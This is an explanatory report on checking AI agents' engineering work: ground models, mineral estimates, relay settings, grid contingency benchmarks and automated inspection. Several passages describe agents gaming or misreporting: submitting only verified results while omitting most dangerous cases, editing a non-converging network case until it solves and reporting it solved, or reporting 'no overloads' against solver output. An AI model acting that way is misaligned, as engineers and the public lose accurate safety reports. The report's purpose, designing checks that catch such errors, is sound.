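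Somebody has to check the stored method. The instructions that Youwai and colleagues published for sizing a footing give its area as (V ± M/e) / q, where V is the vertical load, M the overturning moment, q the allowable pressure and e the ratio M/V. M/e therefore equals V, so the moment cancels out and the area is either 2V/q or zero. The larger area is safe while the load stays near the middle of the footing, but an agent that followed the formula literally would give every footing with the same vertical load the same area, however strong the wind.

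### The weak layer at Mount Polley

Engineers have missed dangerous layers in the ground without using AI. On 4 August 2014, the tailings dam at the Mount Polley gold and copper mine in British Columbia broke, releasing 25 million cubic metres of waste and water, according to The Northern Miner's *Flawed dam design caused Mount Polley spill, panel says*. The expert panel that investigated traced the breach to a layer of clay, left by a glacial lake, about 8 metres below the base of the dam (Mount Polley Review Panel, 2015).

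The Mount Polley Review Panel concluded that the main fault was in the design, which hadn't allowed for the complexity of the glacial ground. The site investigation therefore missed that the clay was continuous near the breach and could fail "undrained". When a load on clay increases faster than water can drain out, the water carries the extra load and the clay gains little strength. *Mount Polley mine tailings impoundment was on the brink of failure* reports panel member Steven Vick as saying that the original drilling wasn't designed to detect such small features, and that the clay's behaviour changed once the dam reached a certain height.

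According to Water Power Magazine, the province's mines minister said there had been "no warning signs" and that nobody could have foreseen the failure without knowing the strength and location of that layer. This is true, but finding such layers is the purpose of a site investigation. The panel, however, had the advantage of knowing where the dam had broken.

An AI agent could easily repeat this error. If a mine asks one to recheck a dam each time the dam is raised, the agent can change the height, keep the old layers and strengths, and report a new factor of safety. The calculation would look current even though the ground investigation behind it was old. An engineer has to check whether the new load takes any layer beyond the range tested, and whether anyone has drilled for the layers that the geological history makes likely.

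According to the panel, quoted in ENR, the dam wouldn't have failed if its downstream slope had been flattened in recent years, as the original design proposed. A flatter slope provides a margin of safety against layers the firm hasn't found, and a firm that uses an agent to trim a slope to the minimum factor of safety removes that margin.

### Mineral resource estimates

Mining companies also use boreholes to estimate how much metal a deposit holds. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data* (2026) describes the standard tool, kriging, which estimates the grade (metal content) of undrilled rock from the samples around it, usually within boundaries that geologists have drawn. Kriging takes a weighted average of those samples, so its map is smoother than the real deposit. The same paper reports that neural networks at the Jundee mine modelled narrow, rich gold veins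 and improved on kriging in precision (fewer false finds) or recall (fewer missed veins), but the networks relied on dense underground drilling. A new prospect has few boreholes, so this result is weak evidence that the method will work there.

Investors can't inspect the rock, so stock exchanges require a named person to vouch for the estimate. In Australia, Listing Rule 5.6 makes listed companies follow the JORC Code, according to *No JORCing matter* by the law firm HopgoodGanim. The code relies on a "Competent Person", who must assess, control and accept responsibility for the technical quality of the data, according to AusIMM's *JORC Competent Person* (2022).

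The committee behind the JORC Code was still finalising a new version in March 2026 (JORC, 2026). The 2024 draft would have let a Competent Person rely on a "Specialist" with at least five years' relevant experience and membership of a professional body that can discipline its members (Mallesons, *Your guide to the 2024 Draft JORC Code*). An AI system could not have met that definition. The 2025 draft dropped the definition, but the committee said that a Competent Person still shouldn't blindly accept a specialist's material (Allens, *Latest updates to the next version of the JORC Code*, 2025).

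CSA (2025), a proposal from Canada's securities regulators, would make clear that all technical disclosure must be based on information that a qualified person prepared or approved. The word "approved" could allow an AI agent to draft an estimate. But it would be odd to require the person approving it to understand a human specialist's work and let them take an agent's on trust. Goodfellow, a practitioner, made the same point about AI tools for mining data, telling The Northern Miner that "it's your name on the data".

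### Checks for ground that nobody can see

The easiest check is to compare the model with the raw logs. Ordinary software can draw each original log at its true position on the cross-section and overlay the agent's layers, so that a reviewer can see a merged layer or a wrong depth. The agent should also copy every remark word for word into a list, and a geologist should mark each one as used or irrelevant, so that a remark about seepage, for example, is much harder to overlook.

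The ground model should show where it is uncertain. A geologist can draw solid lines where boreholes met a boundary and dashed lines where the boundary is inferred, and give a range of depths between boreholes. The engineer then runs the design at both ends of the range. Mining has gone further by using simulation to produce many possible versions of a deposit that all fit the boreholes. At a March 2026 event recorded in CRIRSCO's *Towards Probabilistic Mineral Resources and Reserves* (2026), speakers discussed using such methods in public reporting. If an AI agent supplies the range, it needs testing like any other output, because the agent can make it up.

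A firm can test an agent's ground model by withholding one borehole, having the agent build the model from the others, and comparing the prediction with the withheld log. If the agent puts the clay at 7 metres, give or take one, and the log shows it at 11, the agent's range is too narrow. Repeating the test with each borehole in turn costs almost nothing, but it can't reveal a layer that none of the boreholes reached.

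The firm needs a second interpretation, drawn by another geologist from the raw logs and the site's history before seeing the agent's section, because a reviewer who has seen that section will tend to adjust it rather than draw a new one. Geoscientists Canada similarly advises deriving all or some AI results by other means. A new borehole is most useful where the two sections differ. *Intelligent prospector v2.0* (2024) applies related reasoning to mineral exploration, where an AI planner works from several hypotheses written by people, because uncertainty about the geology itself is critical when data are scarce.

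Instruments can find some of the remaining errors after construction starts. A piezometer measures water pressure in the ground, and an inclinometer measures sideways movement at depth. The engineer sets trigger levels in advance and names who must act. For the sandy slope, a reading of 13 kPa could trigger daily inspections, and 17 kPa could trigger closing the road below and starting to drain the slope. An agent can watch the readings but shouldn't be able to change the trigger levels. A sensor has to be in the layer that moves, and the firm chooses its position using the same ground model that may be wrong, so at least one sensor should go where the two interpretations disagree.

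## Electrical design, protection settings and grid studies

Electrical engineers can measure far more of what they design than ground engineers can, but the protective relay is an exception. It trips a circuit breaker when it detects a fault and otherwise leaves the breaker closed, so a wrong setting can stay in service for years before a fault exposes it. Engineers calculate relay settings from network studies, and AI agents can now run many of these studies.

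### Three studies of a network

A load-flow study calculates how much power each line carries, and the voltage at each busbar (a point where lines meet), for a given pattern of generation and demand. Suppose two parallel lines, A and B, carry 90 megawatts (MW) to a town. The power divides in inverse proportion to the lines' reactance, which is their opposition to alternating current. If B has twice the reactance of A, A carries 60 MW and B carries 30 MW.

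A contingency study repeats the load flow with equipment out of service. Engineers call the loss of one item N-1 and the loss of two N-2. If a town draws 90 MW through line A, which can carry 100 MW, and line B, which can carry 80, then A can carry the full load when B is lost. Losing A overloads B by about 13%, and if B then trips as well, the town loses power. On a large network, such failures can spread quickly. *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), by WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, describes a cascade that followed a planned line outage in 2025 and left roughly 250,000 customers without power. The grid lost 4.5 gigawatts of generation in less than six seconds. WECC says several factors contributed.

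A short-circuit study calculates the current that flows when a conductor touches the ground or another conductor. In an 11-kilovolt network, each phase is at about 6,350 volts to ground, so if the path to the fault has an impedance of 1.59 ohms, about 4,000 amperes will flow. Engineers use this figure to choose breakers that can interrupt the current and to set the relays that trip them.

### Searching for the worst outages

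Contingency studies get large because the number of possible combinations of outages grows fast. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can pick the right combinations to study. The standard test network had 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible pairs of outages. An agent could run an exact calculation on only 80 pairs and then had to submit the 20 worst. A hidden evaluator had calculated all 1,035, and the main score gave credit only for pairs that the agent had both tested and submitted. The table gives averages over eight variants of the network.

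| Method | Pairs tested | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: test the pairs whose lines already carry the most | 80 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30% |
| Random choice | 80 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8% |
| Command-R | 19 | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1% |

The agents' tools included the fixed rule's ranking, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the rule by testing the top 80 pairs on that list. GPT-5.5's results also varied a lot between the eight variants. Qwen3.5's scores were identical to those of a different ranking, so it probably just worked down that list. Mistral-Nemo stopped early and repeated tests it had already run. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only about one run in eight. None of the agents tried to relieve the overloads by changing which generators ran, although they had a tool for it.

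Every pair GPT-5.5 submitted had an exact calculation behind it, but on average it missed 14 of the 20 worst pairs. Its reports would be hard to fault on reading, and a checker who reran the submitted pairs would confirm all of them. To find the omissions, the checker needs to see which pairs the agent left out and why. Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for an unsupported claim that a dangerous case is secure, and a manager who read the 20 submitted pairs as a complete list of the dangers would be making such a claim.

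The test covered only overheating and lines cut off from the network, not voltage, and Mylonas and colleagues warn that it can't replace a full security analysis. The limit of 80 is also artificial for such a small network. Ordinary software can run all 1,035 of these simplified calculations without an agent choosing among them, and a firm with a network this size should do that. Choosing matters more when each case needs a long simulation, or when a network has a thousand lines and therefore 499,500 pairs.

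### Compact problems and commercial software

The same model did far better on smaller problems. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) gave agents 41 kinds of task, including fault currents, relay settings and cable sizes. A program recalculated each answer and ignored the agent's explanation, because a well-argued relay setting can still trip the wrong breaker. Numerical answers generally had to be within 0.1%, and an answer that broke any engineering limit scored zero.

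GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex agent, averaged 0.97 out of 1 on the public tasks and 0.995 on newly generated ones. Two other agents scored between 0.95 and 1.00. These tasks supply all the data and ask for a defined result, but in the outage search the agent had to decide what to look at. This probably explains most of the gap between GPT-5.5's results on these tasks and on the outage search. A firm that tests an agent only on textbook exercises will therefore learn little about how it would plan a study.

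Cheaper models did worse, and scores also depended on the software used to run the model. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in one agent program, OpenCode, and 0.44 in another, Aider. This matters to utilities, which may prefer a model they can run on their own computers because network data are often confidential. They should test the exact combination of model and software they plan to use. Each score came from a single run, so small differences mean little.

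One answer from the cheaper models gave a fault current a thousand times too small, possibly from a mix-up of amperes and kiloamperes. An engineer would notice that a short circuit was supposedly drawing less current than the normal load, but the error might go undetected if a program passed the number straight to a breaker schedule. Other answers had a battery charging or discharging past its limits, or were wrong about whether a generator had stayed connected during a voltage dip, as its grid code requires.

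The benchmark also had a common-cause error. In one task, the agents had to locate a faulty section of line from indicator readings and customers' complaints. All three main agents gave the same answer, and the scoring program marked it wrong. Trashchenkov found a bug in the program, which expected an indicator beyond the fault to register the fault current. The benchmark's reference solver had agreed with the program because both used the same function. An engineering firm can make the same mistake if it lets one agent write both a calculation and the script that checks it. Comparing several agents helped here, but all three also failed a battery scheduling task in the same way, so agreement between agents doesn't prove that they are right.

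Neither benchmark required an agent to operate commercial engineering software. In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) connected GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to PSS/E, a Siemens program for transmission planning, through 21 approved functions. From one written request, the Claude agent loaded a Texas test network and simulated ten seconds of operation. It applied a fault at five seconds, cleared it 0.3 seconds later, and saved the voltage and frequency at ten generators. Both models completed the tasks they were given. Etingov and Biswas call this a proof of concept, and they didn't repeat the runs systematically or use a hidden evaluator. They left contingency analysis, where GPT-5.5 did poorly in the other test, to future work.

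The 0.3 seconds in that request is an assumption about how fast the relays will trip. If a real relay takes 0.5 seconds, the generators have longer to fall out of step, and the network looks more stable in the simulation than it is, even if the agent carries out the request perfectly. Someone has to compare the clearing time with the relay settings and the breaker's opening time.

### A correct solver and a wrong result

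Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) propose a sensible rule in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*: an agent should report a number only if a trusted solver produced it and it passed an explicit check against physical and operating limits. They point out that language models present correct and incorrect numbers in the same confident tone, so an operator can't tell them apart without running the solver again.

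The rule prevents invented numbers, but the agent still chooses what goes into the solver. The agent can mishandle the two lines that supply the town in at least three ways.

| What the agent does | What the solver calculates | What finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| Opens last year's case, in which the town needed 75 MW | Losing A puts 75 MW on B, within its limit of 80 | Comparing the demand in the case with the current forecast |
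| Tests the loss of B but not of A | Losing B puts 90 MW on A, within its limit of 100 | Counting the tested outages against the equipment list |
| Tests both and reports "no overloads" | Losing A puts 90 MW on B, over its limit | Taking the results table from the solver's own output file |

Checking the solver's output could catch the misreported result, but the old case would pass because 75 MW is within the limit.

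A load-flow solver works by repeated approximation, and when its results never settle, engineers say that the case hasn't converged. This can mean that somebody entered bad data, or that the network can't supply the load at an acceptable voltage. An agent with permission to edit the case may adjust it until it converges, much as some models in the impossible-problem study repaired the problem and reported "solved". Comparing the edited case with the original, as for any staged change, will reveal the adjustments.

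In one case study by Rojas and colleagues, an agent tried to fix 39 contingency cases. It repaired 17 and cut total violations by about half. A planner can use these results, provided the agent reports the other 22 cases as unrepaired.

### Two relays and one current transformer

Relays have to trip in the right order. If a cable fails in one building on a campus, the relay nearest the fault should disconnect that building before the relay upstream disconnects the whole campus. Engineers arrange this by giving the upstream relay a longer delay. On the standard inverse curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), larger currents produce faster trips:

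t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the trip time in seconds, I is the fault current, Is is the current above which the relay starts to operate, and TMS is the time multiplier setting, which scales the delay. Suppose the largest fault current is 4,000 A and the project requires at least 0.3 seconds between the two relays' trip times, to cover the time the downstream breaker takes to open and the timing errors of both relays.

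A relay can't take thousands of amperes directly, so a current transformer scales the current down. A 600:5 transformer delivers 5 A to the relay when 600 A flow in the cable. The engineer wants the upstream relay to start at 600 A, so he or she enters 5 A in the settings file. But the installed transformer is 400:5, so the relay receives 5 A and starts when only 400 A are flowing.

| | Downstream relay | Upstream relay as designed (600:5) | Upstream relay as built (400:5) |
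|---|---|---|---|
| Starting current in the cable (Is) | 400 A | 600 A | 400 A |
| TMS | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| I/Is at 4,000 A | 10 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Trip time | 0.30 s | 0.62 s | 0.51 s |
| Margin over the downstream relay | – | 0.32 s | 0.21 s |

The settings file contains 5 A and 0.17 in both cases, so it looks normal. With fast breakers and modern relays, 0.21 seconds may still be enough, but with a slow breaker, a fault in one building could cut power to the whole campus. The upstream relay can also trip without any fault. If the campus draws 500 A on a hot afternoon, the relay will disconnect it after about five seconds.

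An 800:5 transformer would cause the opposite problem. The relay would start only at 800 A, so it would never trip for a weak 700 A fault at the end of a long cable, even though the larger margin at 4,000 A would look like an improvement.

People make this mistake without AI, usually because the drawing doesn't match the equipment. An agent that works from drawings could repeat it at every site where they are out of date. Ndusorouwa (2026) reports in *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* that the Electric Power Research Institute is analysing an AI tool that reads a substation's one-line diagram and develops relay settings. Even if the tool reads every symbol correctly, an outdated diagram won't show that the contractor fitted a different transformer.

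### Which checks find the wrong ratio

The easiest check is to photograph the installed current transformer's nameplate and compare it with the ratio used in the calculation. Many current transformers have several ratios, and the one in use depends on which terminals the installer connected, so the technician has to check the wiring as well. An agent could read the photographs, but there are seldom many ratios to check, so a person should confirm each one.

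Secondary injection, a common test, misses this error because it bypasses the faulty part. The technician disconnects the current transformer and feeds current straight into the relay. A 600:5 transformer would reduce a 4,000 A fault to 33.3 A, so the technician injects 33.3 A and the relay trips after 0.62 seconds, as designed. Reading the settings back from the relay would not reveal the error either, because they would match the approved values.

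Primary injection finds the error because the technician sends a known current through the current transformer itself. At 300 A, a 600:5 transformer would deliver 2.5 A, but the 400:5 transformer delivers 3.75 A, which a relay scaled for 600:5 displays as 450 A. Once the equipment is in service, comparing the relay's reading with a separate meter shows the same discrepancy, provided the meter has its own current transformer.

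An independent study finds different errors from those a relay test finds. Suppose the agent calculated the 4,000 A fault current with one of the site's two supply transformers switched off, and the real maximum with both running is 7,000 A. The relays would then trip in 0.24 and 0.47 seconds, a margin of only 0.23 seconds even with the right current transformer. Testing the relays would not reveal this error, because they would operate as set. An engineer who starts from the electricity company's fault data would find it. But if that engineer copies "600:5" from the same one-line diagram, the independent study will repeat the ratio error.

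For each new or changed relay, a firm therefore needs both an independent study and a test that includes the current transformer. MRO, the reliability body for the upper Midwest and parts of Canada, emphasises that commissioning needs enough time and that compressed construction schedules can contribute to relay errors. An agent that drafts settings in an hour doesn't shorten these tests, and a firm shouldn't cut them because drafting was faster.

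### How often people get settings wrong

Grid bodies in North America count protection misoperations, which include relays that trip when they shouldn't, trip too slowly or don't trip at all. They divide this count by the total number of protection operations to get a misoperation rate (ReliabilityFirst, *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment*, 2025).

| Region and year | Misoperation rate | Share caused by wrong settings |
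|---|---|---|
| Western North America, 2024 | 4.55% | 41% |
| Texas, 2025 | 6.0% | About 25%, including logic and design errors |
| ReliabilityFirst's region (Great Lakes and Mid-Atlantic), 2024 | 7.22% | 17% |

The western figures come from WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), the Texas figures from Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026), and the third row from ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*. Multiplying the two columns gives 1.9%, 1.5% and 1.2%, so wrong settings cause misoperations in roughly one or two of every hundred protection system operations.

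This is the best available human baseline, but it doesn't measure the share of settings that are wrong, because a relay with a bad setting isn't counted until something makes it misoperate. The counted settings have also normally been through a firm's review and commissioning, whereas the benchmark scores measure unchecked work. An agent that gets 98% of its draft settings right is therefore not as good as the engineers in these figures. The counts also cover the main transmission grid, so they are of little use for judging the switchboards in ordinary buildings.

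In the West, misoperations from incorrect settings rose from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024, even though the overall misoperation rate fell. WECC suggests that unfamiliar digital relays and the loss of experienced staff may have contributed. All 104 misoperations from settings, logic or design errors in 2024 involved digital relays, partly because these relays are now so common. Texas RE found that human errors keep recurring because companies lack adequate checking procedures. An AI agent that drafts more settings would be a poor fit for a company with that problem.

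Wrong settings can also cause the more serious kinds of misoperation, such as slow trips. A slow trip leaves the fault on the network for longer, and relays further away have to clear it, usually disconnecting more customers. *NERC MISOPS*, an older study, found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common kind of misoperation, but WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q3 2025* recorded three slow trips during faults that quarter, all from wrong settings. Across North America, misoperations were involved in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC reported for 2024, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*.

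Ndusorouwa reports that NERC's protection working group plans to publish its first annual misoperation analysis by the end of 2026, focusing on wrong settings and relay failures. The analysis should provide better figures, but it may still be hard to see what AI contributes, because none of the ten causes WECC uses to classify misoperations identifies whether a person or an AI system drafted the setting. An electrical firm can record this in its own files now, while it has few AI-drafted settings to go back through.

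### What grid bodies say about AI

Grid bodies have so far written more about machine learning for forecasts and operator support than about agents that draft settings. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes systems that give its operators insights and recommendations. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, calls AI's potential enormous but expects it to take time to realize, and lists five needs that must be met first.

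Texas RE, which monitors reliability in ERCOT's area, classes AI as a moderate risk. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, Dziho (2026) calls AI a tool and "not a replacement for engineers or operators". He recommends clear ownership and validation of data, human review of recommendations, and role-based access. One of his teaching examples shows why reviewers can't rely on overall accuracy. A model for identifying busbars at risk of abnormal voltage was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 that were at risk, so a control room that inspected only the flagged busbars would overlook those five.

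NERC's protection working group is the group closest to addressing AI's use in relay settings, but it has only just begun. According to Ndusorouwa, members brainstormed in June 2026 about how AI could be used in protection, and a small group is writing a short paper. A firm that is offered a tool for turning one-line diagrams into settings can test it without waiting for the paper. It can try the tool on a finished substation and add a nameplate photograph that conflicts with the diagram.

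## Inspection and maintenance

A relay test shows that equipment works on the day of the test. Over the following years, steel corrodes, trees grow towards power lines and water gets into concrete, so owners and their engineers have to keep inspecting. In each inspection cycle, they collect images and readings, find and rank defects, issue work orders, close the orders when crews have made the repairs, and decide when to inspect again. An AI system can do part of each step, and its worst errors are those that stop people from inspecting.

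### The crack in the Memphis bridge

People make these errors too. The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis on two large arches. Long steel boxes called tie girders stop the ends of each arch from spreading. On 11 May 2021, inspectors from the consultancy Michael Baker International were checking the hanger cables when they saw that one tie girder had partly fractured. The bridge stayed closed until 2 August, and the work cost $10 million, according to Tudor (2022), in *National Roadshow Series*. Tudor directed the Arkansas Department of Transportation (ARDOT), which manages the bridge's inspections.

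The crack in the I-40 bridge had been visible for years. *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley et al., 2021) reproduces a frame from a May 2019 drone video that shows the crack, and a kayaker's 2016 photograph that seems to show it. The Michael Baker team that shot the video was inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge, not the steel below, according to ARDOT (2021). ARDOT's own inspection in September 2020 found no structural deficiencies.

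ARDOT dismissed the inspector responsible. He blamed unsafe access equipment, but the agency disputes this, according to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*. The agency's later review, described in Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*, also criticised managers who hadn't acted on his colleagues' complaints. He had inspected the same spans in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. In 2018 a different inspector, new to that part of the bridge, also missed the crack.

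This bridge shows that inspectors can miss a visible crack for years while a picture of it is on file, but one case isn't enough to tell how often they miss cracks. An AI system might well have done better with the drone video, because it can search every frame for damage, including parts of the picture the pilot wasn't trying to film. But somebody would have had to have it check the girders, and it would have needed to recognise a crack in painted steel.

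### Collecting images and readings

*Smartphone-Based, Field-Deployed AI Inspection System for Power Distribution Infrastructure* (Masabathula, Vanapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed recent field trial. In July 2026, utility staff used a smartphone app to survey 3,810 poles on five feeders (local distribution lines) in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Software then checked for leaning poles, tilted crossarms (the bars that carry the wires), branches too close to the wires, and transformers too close to the ground. Most of the researchers work for the utility.

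The software first discards photographs it can't use, such as blurred ones. This is sensible, but it can leave gaps in the survey. The researchers discarded 647 of their first 2,448 pole photographs and 672 of 1,148 transformer photographs when preparing their training data, mostly because of a bad angle or a hidden base. A pole crowded by trees is hard to photograph and may also be the most likely to have a branch on its wires. If the database lists such a pole as surveyed with no defect, nobody will go back to check it. A firm therefore needs a third result, "not inspected", and should compare the usable photographs with its list of assets before calling a survey complete.

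A sharp photograph can hide a defect too. The Indian system counts a pole as leaning if it appears more than 10° from vertical in the picture. Masabathula and colleagues point out that this apparent angle isn't the pole's physical angle. A pole that leans 15° straight towards the camera looks upright, and one that leans 15° in a direction 60° away from the plane of the picture appears to lean by only about 8°. A second photograph from the side would show both poles leaning more than 10°.

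The transformer check also depends on the pole length in the utility's database, which the photograph doesn't show. The transformer stands on a raised base, the plinth, and less of the plinth is visible after a road crew resurfaces the ground around it. The software divides the pole's height in the picture by the plinth's height and reports a risk if the ratio exceeds a limit based on the recorded pole length. For example, if 7.25 metres of a 9-metre pole and 1.58 metres of plinth show above the new surface, the ratio is 4.6. The limit for a 9-metre pole is 4.1, so the software reports a risk. If the database wrongly gives the pole's length as 11 metres, the limit rises to 5.0 and the software reports no risk. Measuring a few poles on site would show whether the database is reliable enough for this check.

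### Finding defects on new sites

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real defects it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags by mistake. Both can change, usually for the worse, when the detector moves from its test images to a new site.

In the Indian trial, by contrast, the check for branches near wires did better in the pilot than in validation. It missed 21.8% of the risky images in the validation set, which the researchers had used to tune it, but only 6.6% of the risky ones among 3,298 pilot images. False alarms fell from 11.0% to 8.7%. This may be because the researchers had picked validation images with plenty of vegetation near the line, which are probably harder to judge than images of an ordinary stretch. The correct answers for the pilot images also came mainly from field staff and were reviewed by experts, so a branch that the staff, the experts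 and the check all missed would be counted as a correct result. The published error rates for leaning poles and tilted crossarms come from test images, not from the pilot.

In *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether it matters that a model has seen a site before. They trained two models on drone photographs of power-line parts: ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that also accepts images. The table shows the share of each category that the models identified correctly, averaged over sound parts and five types of defect.

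| Test photographs | Qwen3-VL-8B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs, but of towers that also appeared in training | 92% | 97% |
| Nine towers that did not appear in training | 76% | 68% |
| Repeat with 14 towers that did not appear in training, average of three runs | 91% | 95% |

On the nine new towers, ResNet-50 identified 62% of the birds' nests, compared with 97% on familiar towers. Both models failed almost completely on one rare type of damage, which lowered their averages. But the repeat with 14 towers showed hardly any drop, so the result depends a lot on which towers are in the test. A supplier's good result at one new site is therefore weak evidence of how well its system will work at the next.

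Firms can also easily overlook that a model was trained on images of the site where it is tested. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, which covered only whether a part was defective, nearly 98% of the test items seemed to share a source photograph with a training item. Models that the researchers had trained for the task missed 5% to 10% of the defects there. Four general models without that training missed 40% to 64%, although they weren't the strongest models available in 2026. A smaller general model, InternVL3.5-2B, never called a defective part sound, so its supplier could truthfully advertise a miss rate of zero, but it answered "cannot judge" for 20% of the defective parts and flagged 70% of the sound ones.

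Published field trials on facades, dams and slopes are hard to find, so most of the evidence for facades comes from image collections. *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (2026) combines 12 public datasets but excludes images with irrelevant clutter, whereas photographs from real sites tend to be full of scaffolding and cables. *FORTRESS* (2025) presents a model that outlines damage in images. On datasets unlike its training data, the model reached an F1 score, which combines missed damage and false alarms, of 0.75 for facades, 0.74 for bridges and 0.73 for tunnels. If missed damage and false alarms are equal, a score of 0.75 means the model misses a quarter of the damaged area.

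Rare defects make automated inspection harder. *Synergistic Perception and Generative Recomposition* (2026) links poor results on new facades to the extreme imbalance between common and rare defects. *Deep Learning in Automated Power Line Inspection* (2025), a review, warns that models trained on labelled examples often miss types of defect absent from their training data. Dams age differently from one another, so the owner of a dam or slope should treat a detector as untested until it has worked on that site.

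### Ten thousand items and a hundred defects

Suppose a utility photographs 10,000 items, of which 100 have serious defects. Its detector flags 95% of those 100 items and 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious defect | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged items, or 16%, have a serious defect, although both rates sound good. Sound items outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. This effect is hard to see in test sets because far too many of their items are defective. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, 38% of the items were defective. Their best language model missed 5.1% of the defects and had a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, so about 99% of its flags were right. With the same two rates on a line where 1% of parts are defective, only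 about 60% of its flags would be right.

If a person needs five minutes per item, the detector still cuts checking time from 833 hours to 49. But five serious defects remain among the 9,410 unflagged items that nobody checks, and automation bias makes it less likely that anyone will.

A random sample of the unflagged items has to be very large to reliably find even one of the five missed defects. If the sample covers a fraction f of the items, it leaves out any one defect with a probability of 1 − f, and all five with a probability of about (1 − f)⁵. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, (1 − f)⁵ has to be 0.05, which gives f = 0.45, or about 4,240 items. A more typical sample of 5%, or about 470 items, would find none of the defects 77% of the time, and a manager could easily report that as a clean audit.

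### Planting known defects

A firm can measure the miss rate with much less work by seeding errors, because it already knows where they are. It mixes 60 unmarked photographs of known defects into the batch and counts how many the detector flags. A detector that missed 5% of such defects would have a 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, chance of finding all 60, so if it finds them all, the firm can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. Zhang and colleagues approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of defects when the detector has missed none.

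A detector has to find more than 95% of defects to pass this test reliably. The one in the example would miss three of the 60 on average, and after three misses the true miss rate could be as high as about 12%. Even a detector that missed only 1% of defects would fail to find all 60 almost half the time. It makes more sense to estimate how many real defects could remain than to treat any miss as a failure. In the example, the detector found 95 real defects, so if its miss rate is at most 5%, about five at most remain (95 × 0.05 / 0.95). With a miss rate of 12%, about 13 could remain.

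These limits apply only to defects that resemble the planted ones. On the nine new towers, Qwen3-VL-8B identified 84% of the rust but only 9% of the rare damage, so a test using 60 planted photographs of rust would not have shown how often it missed the rare damage. *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) explores using computer-generated defects to make up for a shortage of real training examples. Using them in a test is riskier, because a detector trained on generated images might recognise the generator's quirks instead of the defect. Real defects from other sites, confirmed by the crews who repaired them, are better test cases. Even these probably make the test slightly too easy, because they exclude defects that nobody has found.

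Planted photographs also test only the steps after a photograph is taken. Mixing 60 of them into a batch wouldn't have revealed that nobody was getting a good look at the girder in Memphis. To test whether the inspection team, human or drone, can see the awkward parts of a structure, a firm can fix small numbered tags there and ask the team to report the numbers. The firm also has to remove the planted photographs before it issues work orders, or it will send a crew to repair a defect the structure doesn't have. A modest random sample is still worthwhile because it can reveal a kind of defect that nobody thought to plant.

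### Ranking defects and issuing work orders

The Indian survey found 1,222 defects, and crews had repaired 84 by the end of the study. Masabathula and colleagues explain that most repairs require the utility to switch off the line, and that permission for this was hard to get. With such a backlog, the order of repairs matters more than finding another hundred defects. Crews had repaired 32 of the 93 tilted crossarms, but only 34 of the 900 problems with branches, 3 of the 157 leaning poles and none of the 12 low transformers. They may have chosen repairs that fitted into a planned outage rather than prioritizing defects that could kill somebody.

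An AI system can rank defects in the wrong order if it sorts them by detection confidence instead of danger. A detector may assign 98% confidence to a patch of surface rust in good light and only 55% to a thin dark line across a weld, which puts the weld at the bottom of the list. The confidence score also doesn't reflect whether the damaged part is a handrail or a tie girder that holds up a span. An engineer should list the parts whose failure could bring down the structure or electrocute someone, and any flag on a listed part should go to an engineer the same day, regardless of its confidence score.

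An agent that turns findings into work orders can attach a defect to the neighbouring pole because the phone's location was off by a few metres, or merge findings that only look like duplicates. The 1,222 defects were on 1,141 poles, so an agent that allowed one order per pole would have dropped 81 defects. The Indian system avoids this by tracking each defect separately, so if a crew fixes only some of them, the rest stay open. An agent can do only limited damage if it can propose orders but not close them.

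### Closing the order

After a repair in the Indian trial, the crew took another photograph, and the system decided whether the defect was gone. Masabathula and colleagues report no error rate for this decision. If the system misses uncut branches as often as the original check missed risky ones (6.6%), it would close the order for about one in 15 photographs of an uncut branch. A crew whose photograph fails can also take another. If the tries were independent, an uncut branch would pass within five tries 29% of the time. Real tries wouldn't be independent, and few crews set out to cheat, but an awkward camera angle can make an uncut branch pass by accident.

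An agent that closes orders based on documents has even weaker evidence that the work was done. An invoice or a "works complete" email is only the contractor's claim. At Memphis, the file contained a report for every annual inspection, but ARDOT's review found that the reports didn't show who had inspected which part of the bridge, or when. An agent that read them would have found every inspection complete, even though they contained no evidence that anyone had looked at the cracked weld.

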